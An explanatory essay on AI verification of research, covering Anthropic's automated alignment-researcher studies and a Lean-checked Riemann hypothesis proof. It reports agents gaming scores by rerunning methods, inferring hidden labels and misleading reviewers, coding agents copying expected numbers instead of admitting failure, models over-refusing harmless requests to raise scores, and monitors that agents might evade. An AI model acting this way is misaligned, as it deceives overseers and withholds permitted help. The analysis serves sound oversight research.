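Some people who check research may hand the whole job to AI. The AI company K-Dense cites an analysis by Pangram Labs that classified about 21% of 76,139 peer reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated, up from 16.9% a year earlier. These figures are estimates, because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. The conference had already threatened to reject the papers of people who hid their use of language models.

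### What has changed with newer models

The 37% reproduction rate for AI-led teams is out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers and let them work without human help. Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced every tested result in 78.0% of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 35.8%. Unlike the 2024 experiment, this study had no human teams and, apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, used only results that had come out the same in three manual runs.

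Some of the data or code was missing for those ten tasks, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents recognised this in all ten when they had only the data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it, so the matching number didn't confirm the paper's result.

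AI has also become much better at finding errors. David Yanagizawa-Drott's group at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each evaluating a real policy, and could not afford to have people review them all. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore tested AI systems on papers with a known error (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026). By February 2026 the best models found about five in six of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July one model found 99%.

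That last figure applies to papers with a single error of a type the benchmark covers. Detection gets worse when a paper has several errors, and people can't rely on the systems' confidence scores to decide which papers they can safely skip. The human-only teams in 2024 found about 22% of known errors, but they worked on different papers with different errors, so the two figures don't show whether people or machines are better at finding errors.

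People now need an experiment that compares a 2026 model working alone with a person using the same model. Brodeur and colleagues cite many earlier studies of other kinds of decisions, in which a person with an AI often did no better than the AI alone. If the same is true of checking research, a human reviewer may be accountable for the result without making it more likely to be right.

People may still be needed to find the errors that nobody has thought to put in a benchmark. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in The Economist on an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University. Toda found that in economic theory, AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not reliably replace the human judgment that finds it. This is the opposite of the division of labour described earlier, in which machines search for errors and experts confirm them.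 The difference may arise because a benchmark for policy papers can list typical mistakes, such as a wrong sample or a misreported estimate, while a theoretical argument can go wrong in ways specific to that argument.

### What a sign-off is worth

Ding and colleagues argue that adding a person to an automated project does not by itself turn a claim into a verified one. A sign-off is evidence only to the extent that the person would have refused to sign if the claim were wrong, and hardly anyone measures how often that happens. The point can be put as a formula. Suppose a fraction e of papers contain a serious error, a reviewer catches such an error with probability d, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a sound paper with probability f. The chance that an approved paper still contains a serious error is then

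P(error | approved) = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) provides a realistic value for e. It reports on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025, after ordinary peer review. Independent teams found coding or reporting errors in about 63% of them. In roughly a quarter of the 64 articles, at least one problem could have affected the results or their interpretation.

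If a quarter of papers contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 22% of those papers with no false alarms, about 21% of the approved papers still contain one, only slightly less than the original 25%. A reviewer who catches 90% brings the figure down to about 3%. Both reviewers' approvals look the same, so a reader can't tell which kind a paper has.

Even a careful reviewer who receives only the final dataset can't find mistakes that the authors made while preparing it. In the psychology project, teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, which were fully available for fewer than half of the articles. Similarly, the AI auditor that examined automated studies did no better than chance until it received the logs and code.

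A laboratory could estimate d for its own reviewers by occasionally planting known errors in the work they check. This would take some effort, and reviewers might resent it, but developers already test AI verifiers this way. The method fails when nobody knows what the important errors look like, which can happen in hard-to-supervise tasks, including some AI alignment research.

### Four decisions for a person

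If people can check only a little, they should spend their time on the decisions that software can't make. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* proposes a procedure on this principle, with four stages and four decision points, H1 to H4:

- **Stage 0: producing the result.** A person states the goal, the claims and the conditions for accepting them (H1). The AI then does the research.
- **Stage 1: checking with tools.** The list of claims is now fixed. Several tools that work on different principles, such as a proof assistant and a numerical package, check each claim. The AI writes the input for each tool separately and translates it back into plain language. The person then reviews how the AI interpreted anything ambiguous (H2).
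- **Stage 2: auditing the checks.** An AI auditor compares what the tools checked with what the author claimed and logs every mismatch. The person decides whether to try again, accept the mismatch with a label, openly change the claim, or stop (H3).
- **Stage 3: recording who did what.** A report lists which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. The person accepts or rejects the final verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and settles borderline questions of credit (H4).

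The auditor may not choose a reading of a claim because it is the easiest to verify. Without the person's approval, it also may not replace the claim with an easier one, add unstated assumptions, quietly repair the author's argument, loosen a test, or report a claim as verified just because the code ran. If it finds that a check addressed a different statement from the author's, the audit stops until the person decides what to do.

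The auditor sees the fixed claims, the source paper and the final checks, but not the reasoning of the AI that built the checks. This keeps it from accepting a check because the explanation sounded good. Access to the paper may still be a problem, because the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' study became worse at recognising impossible tasks when they could see the paper. Hiding the reported results until the end of the audit might be safer.

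György Eigner and two colleagues, who designed the procedure, tried part of it on two short mathematical claims in October 2026. All three tools proved the first claim, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second claim was that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The AI detected the ambiguity and tested both readings. Two of the tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the third could not decide either.

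This is a good question for H2 because only the author knows which reading was intended. But the trial ended there, without an audit or a final report, and Eigner's team call the example "not an evaluation". They have no figures on how many mismatches the procedure finds or how much human time it takes. One AI also wrote the inputs for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time, and the tools would have agreed on the misreading.

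Eigner's team suggest that people concentrate on claims that are ambiguous or on which the tools disagree. This is a sensible way to save time, but the reviewer would miss a claim that every tool had misread. The procedure still depends on people deciding well at H2 and H3, which nobody has tested.

### What an author signs for

Under the usual rules, someone has to answer for a paper even if machines did most of the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility, so the human authors must disclose its use and answer for what it produced.

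Accountable authors make sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of the work, but they don't have to check every line themselves. The 2024 experiment has hundreds of co-authors, who couldn't each be expected to read every team's ChatGPT transcripts. If a reader questions one team's result, the other co-authors can ask the people who were on that team. An author whose co-workers were AI agents may have only the records to rely on, which is the main practical argument for reporting who decided what.

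The volume of machine-written papers makes this duty harder to meet. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a system called FARS that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or about 17 days. If a team of three spent seven hours on each paper, as in the 2024 experiment, it would need 166 working days to check them. At the detection rates in that experiment, the team would still miss most of the errors.

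Pal and Mueller propose a dashboard that helps people choose which papers to read, but they say it does not validate claims. One of its main inputs is an automated reviewer's scores. About three quarters of the scores for the 103 papers they studied fell between 5 and 6, so the scores alone are little help in identifying which papers need attention.

AI checkers can check much more research than people can, but they leave people with long lists of possible errors. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Many of these discrepancies may be trivial, but someone has to find out which ones matter.

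A person could sign 166 machine-written papers and honestly promise to look into any complaint, but that promise would be hard to keep if most of the papers were wrong. According to the report that Cowen quotes, an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 Zurich papers. A similar check of 100 articles from the top five economics journals, with a quick human review added, found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But an author responsible for hundreds of papers like the Zurich ones could expect to spend years correcting them. Anyone who wants a signature to mean that the work is probably right has to publish fewer papers or use checkers with a known error rate.

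The question of responsibility also applies to the people who run the checks. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The auditor had two AI agents repeat the analysis and a third check their results, then reported problems without sharing the data or code. Zucman rejected the audit and objected to how it had been promoted. Readers cannot inspect the files or question a named auditor to find out whether the agents made a mistake.

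## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, free to choose methods under a fixed score

If reviewers miss most of the errors in finished research, people might do better to set a trustworthy score before the research begins. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two studies of this arrangement, both on *alignment*, the field of research on making AI systems behave as people intend. People chose the problem and the score, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude models chose the methods.

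### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who train an AI system more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak AI model in place of the human. The weak model labels some examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers measure how well the stronger model performs. The stronger model can outperform the weak one because it learned a lot in earlier training, and imperfect labels may be enough to bring out that knowledge.

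Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced this set-up and a way to score it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the score compares three results:

- W is the performance of the weak teacher.
- S is the performance of the strong student after it trains on the teacher's labels.
- C is the performance of the same strong model after it trains on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling.

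The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

Calculating a PGR requires the correct labels. The researchers had these labels and kept them from the agents, but people supervising a system that knows more than they do would often lack them.

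### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on this problem. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Both the teacher and the student were small open-weight models, so each training run took less than two hours.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents worked for five more days and reached 0.97. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, that would be a rise from 64.6% to 79.4%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

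Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. It sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. People gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

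The agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, agents rushed into full experiments before checking whether an idea's basic assumption was true. When they could choose their own steps, they usually ran a small test first. This finding comes from development runs, so it is less certain than the main result.

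The comparison with the two researchers is also uneven, because they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned the test data into development data. Part of the 0.97 score may therefore come from fitting that particular test.

### Moving the methods to other tasks

Tasks that the agents had not worked on provide better evidence. The researchers used two of the agents' best methods to train models to judge mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on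 the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method treats the teacher's labels as unreliable reports:

1. Ask the strong model which answer it leans toward, using several wordings.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the two sources into a probability that each label is correct.
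4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to improve the estimates and repeat.

The gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4's leanings on the production data were too weak for the method to correct many labels.

The only production test gives no evidence that the agents' methods help at production scale. But it used a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, not the one that reached 0.97, and the team tried only a very simple way of reading the model's leanings. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore went too far in reporting that the results had "vanished in production". Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they start with.

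### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same method many times and kept the version that happened to score highest, or used the server's scores to work out some of the hidden labels.

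Running a program to find out whether it works, though normally sensible, defeats the purpose here because the study is about supervising a model when nobody has an independent way to check its answers. The PGR does not measure whether a method would still work in that situation, so someone has to look at the method itself.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions did little to stop the hacking unless the limit was as tight as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

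Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks. It recommends using tests the agents can't tamper with and having people inspect both the results and the methods. A standard held-out test might have missed some of the hacks. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, because those questions contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat replies, where shortcuts were harder to find, and recommend testing the agents' methods on completely new datasets.

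People could still follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They don't expect this to last if researchers reward agents only for results, since future methods may be much harder to understand.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and replaced the single problem with ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. The agents had to find training methods that reduced each one.

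People chose the ten failures, the small open models that had them, and three to five benchmarks for each failure. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to make sure it measured the intended behaviour. Five agents then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents shared a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Across the ten failures, they proposed 1,601 methods.

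On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap, because the model has gained 0.3 of a possible 0.6. These are the combined scores of the winning methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
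|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
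| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

### Why neglecting one benchmark costs so much

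The combined score is a *geometric mean*. For n benchmarks with closed fractions c₁ to cₙ, it is

G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks, and a second closes 90% on two of them and nothing on the third. Both have an ordinary average of 60%. The first method's geometric mean is also 60%, but the second's is zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. If the second method improves to 10% on the third benchmark, its ordinary average rises to 63%, but its geometric mean is only 43%.

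Agents working toward this score therefore have a strong reason to improve the weakest result, but the score does not protect behaviour that no benchmark measures.

Chen and colleagues also had to change the formula for a later experiment, in which agents worked on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The larger models in that experiment already did well on most of them, so a method could easily leave one unchanged, which would have made an ordinary geometric mean zero. They instead took the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one behaviour and left the other nine unchanged would score 8%.

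### Papers written before the results

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, its data and its reasons for the approach. The system froze the paper before anyone knew the result, so the agent could not later change its explanation to fit the result.

One Claude monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched the paper and that the paper included everything a reader would need to repeat the work. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

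A person can use the papers to investigate any method, but reading all 1,601 at 20 minutes each would take more than 13 working weeks. In practice, people can focus on the highest-scoring methods and leave most of the checking to the monitors.

Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark for each failure as a held-out test, stored under a separate user account that the agents' account had no permission to read. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on this test for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they ran the final test with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents difficult situations and converses with the model, and an AI judge scores the model's worst behaviour. The chosen methods beat the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times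 as large.

But the best benchmark score did not always mean the best behaviour in the audit. Chen and colleagues compared methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

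### What human research directions added

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents' higher scores do not show that they were better researchers, because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while people could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The best of 150 scores is also likely to benefit from luck. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the agents' winning methods over several runs, while the 20% is an average of six human proposals,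 good and bad.

Another experiment is more relevant to which decisions people need to make. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas. They had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could switch to another approach if that clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

Giving each agent a different human idea did not help either. For jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams with no human idea, teams with one shared idea, and teams whose five agents each got a different idea, with seven runs of each type. Five different ideas made the search broader at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

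These results seem to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model, began with a shared survey of the literature, and received detailed proposals instead of vague suggestions. Any of these differences might explain the change, but neither study isolates their effects.

The August experiment also does not show that agents can do without human ideas, because the agents in all 60 runs read research that people had written. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

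The agents chose their own hypotheses about how to solve a problem, but someone else had already decided that the problem was deception or sycophancy, which benchmarks would measure it, and what counted as an unacceptable side effect. The result therefore supports letting agents choose methods for a set problem, but provides no evidence about whether they would choose the right problems.

### One benchmark was not enough

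People's choice of benchmarks made a much bigger difference. In one experiment, a team of agents working on prompt injection received a score from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse.

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out test for prompt injection. If the researchers had relied on that test alone, they would have thought the method worked well in general, because a held-out test can reveal only the weaknesses it measures.

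Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working toward a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark. On other benchmarks, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to general improvements, and recommend using as many as possible.

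A model can also score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing too much. Chen and colleagues expected this and checked whether each model still answered harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, well below the required minimum of 58%.

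The same conflict appeared when 12 agents spent a week improving ten behaviours at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best score among models that passed every check was 21.6. Of the 73 models that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests. Without this extra check, the search would have chosen the less useful model that scored 48.0. The check worked because people had anticipated the easiest way to raise the score.

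### What the safeguards could miss

After each run, another Claude monitor read the agents' complete records, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some cases falling into more than one group. None of the 39 became a winning method, and the only one to reach a top three was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

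The true number may be higher. The monitor found many cases because the agents wrote down what they were doing, for example by calling a rerun "just a lottery". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The check on general ability could miss substantial drops. It tested each model on 300 questions about general knowledge, 200 mathematics problems and 200 sets of instructions, and rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 questions, a score of 70% has an interval of about 6 points on either side, so two such scores must be nearly 13 points apart before their intervals separate. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check generally misses drops smaller than about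 11 to 13 points.

Several winning methods came close to that limit. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking experiment. Chance could partly explain each drop, but a fall in all ten cases suggests the methods do weaken instruction following. The online version of the paper now says the methods "largely" preserve general ability. Another version has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

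The failures have to be "well-characterized" because the agents need a score to work toward. Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to study. Others may appear only when an agent works on something for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures are likely, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a full test. Someone would still have to decide whether the new test measured the right thing.

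### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a powerful model improved much smaller ones. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 according to a general index of AI performance. The early version had received some training on good behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

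Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full alignment training, closed 72%.

The result is impressive for so little data, but the two numbers are not equally good evidence. Sonnet 5 chose its solution using scores from this audit, so the 65% may partly reflect a good fit to the test. Anthropic's full training must also address many problems beyond the ten the audit covers. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole, and they did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

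The capability gap was also small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on the index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. This success therefore does not show that a model could safely train a much more capable successor.

### When human approval is poor evidence

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no reliable score. The paper concerns a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. People would use the research to estimate the chance that the new agent is *scheming*, that is, secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.

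Nobody can measure this chance directly, because giving the agent real opportunities to cause harm would be too dangerous. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the new agent. This task is hard to supervise because there is no clear standard for a correct answer and human judgement may be systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues describe two kinds of failure that can happen even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

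An agent might get a single result wrong by running an honesty test correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as putting the words "scheming test" in a file name that the model under test can see. Later, agents may produce arguments that people cannot follow.

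Human researchers make mistakes too, and science usually corrects them over time. Most physicists once believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because people might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Even if every study is sound, people can draw too strong a conclusion from all of them together. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and they have ten studies, each of which would miss scheming half the time but never raise a false alarm. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

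Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how AI models work. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, and if it is, every study will miss any scheming. After ten reassuring results, the chance of scheming is about 9%, which is roughly 90 times higher. Studies by AI agents are especially likely to share weaknesses like this because the agents may have the same training, data and underlying model. There may also be so many studies that people can't work out how they depend on one another.

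Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. One is *generalisation*, training agents on tasks people can check and hoping the skill carries over to tasks they can't. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use that skill to design a better one. But to confirm the skill has carried over, people need some way to judge the harder task, or a theory good enough to predict what the agent will do.

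The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, a set of methods that help people supervise work they could not judge alone. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to one small point that a person can check. This works only if the smaller questions are easier to judge, and some may still divide experts. People also have to combine the answers, and existing methods don't do this well when the same uncertainty affects several answers.

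### How far the August results answer the objection

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and say that their tasks are safer to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. That is a good answer for choosing between two training methods, but people must still judge whether a benchmark for deception measures the kind of deception that would matter in a real system. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the tasks that are hard to supervise.

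The experiments show that some errors in single results can be found. The prompt-injection method that looked successful on one benchmark failed on two others, and Petri provided another check with new situations. But the researchers found these errors because they could measure the behaviour in a different way, and the study did not include a problem for which no such measurement exists.

It also did not combine its findings into an estimate of whether a model is safe. Doing so would require care because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, looked for cheating, and ran and judged the final audits. If these models make the same mistake about what counts as deception, several checks that seem separate could all miss the same problem.

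The methods carried over from the benchmarks to new tests and larger models, which is encouraging for the first remedy, but the researchers could measure performance in each new setting. In the April study, Anthropic suggested that better weak-to-strong methods might eventually help train agents to judge research that is harder to check. Calculating a PGR for that research would require correct judgements to compare with. Without them, people would have to trust that a method that worked on measurable tasks still worked there.

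Handing the benchmarks over to agents would make the problem worse. People invented the PGR and chose the tests in both studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually, and a hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all later research that uses the measure.

Researchers can already study some of these risks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can check, to see whether oversight methods help the non-experts reach the right answer. Agents could also work on research problems that people have solved since the agents' training data ended. In a third test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would extend experiments on human reviewers from single papers to conclusions drawn from many papers.

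## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In alignment research, people often have no reliable way to tell whether a conclusion is right. But in mathematics, if someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, software can determine whether the proof is correct, however long it is and whoever wrote it. In November 2026, this allowed mathematicians to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, before anyone understood it.

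### A proof without a paper

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the *zeta function*, which encodes information about the prime numbers. He conjectured that the function's zeros, the inputs where its value is 0, all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula predicts how many primes lie below a given number about as accurately as possible. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that assume it, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

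On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments. He released it without a paper. He and Claude had drafted one, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

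Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. An older method of Stepanov's proves a version of the hypothesis for certain curves by using polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition, called multiplicity. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the project toward a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed the decisive step, imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge says that Claude outpaced him near the end and that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

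A person therefore selected the problem and shared the choice of methods with a machine. Other mathematicians had already written the definition of success into Lean's library.

### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives background on Lean, a program that checks such proofs. Lean users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

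To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first needs a *definition* of "even", such as that n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The user then needs a *formal statement* of the claim: for all m and n, if both are even, so is m + n. The *proof* is that m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = 2(a + b). Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its *kernel*, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules.

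The rules start from *axioms*, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they let a user treat two statements as the same if each implies the other, pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and treat equivalent objects as equal. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the author was careless or an AI trying to get a high score. Ding and colleagues ranked formal proof checkers first among verification signals for this reason.

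Until recently, writing machine-checked proofs was too laborious for most research. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained what people should ask when someone says that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, sets out four questions:

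1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians care about?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 21 November 2026) answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last.

**The statement.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it reads:

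for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros. The zeta function goes to infinity at s = 1 and has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns an arbitrary value at that point, and its statement of the hypothesis excludes it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his argument, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Loeffler and Stoll's project also produced a proof of a classical theorem about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions behind the statement are right.

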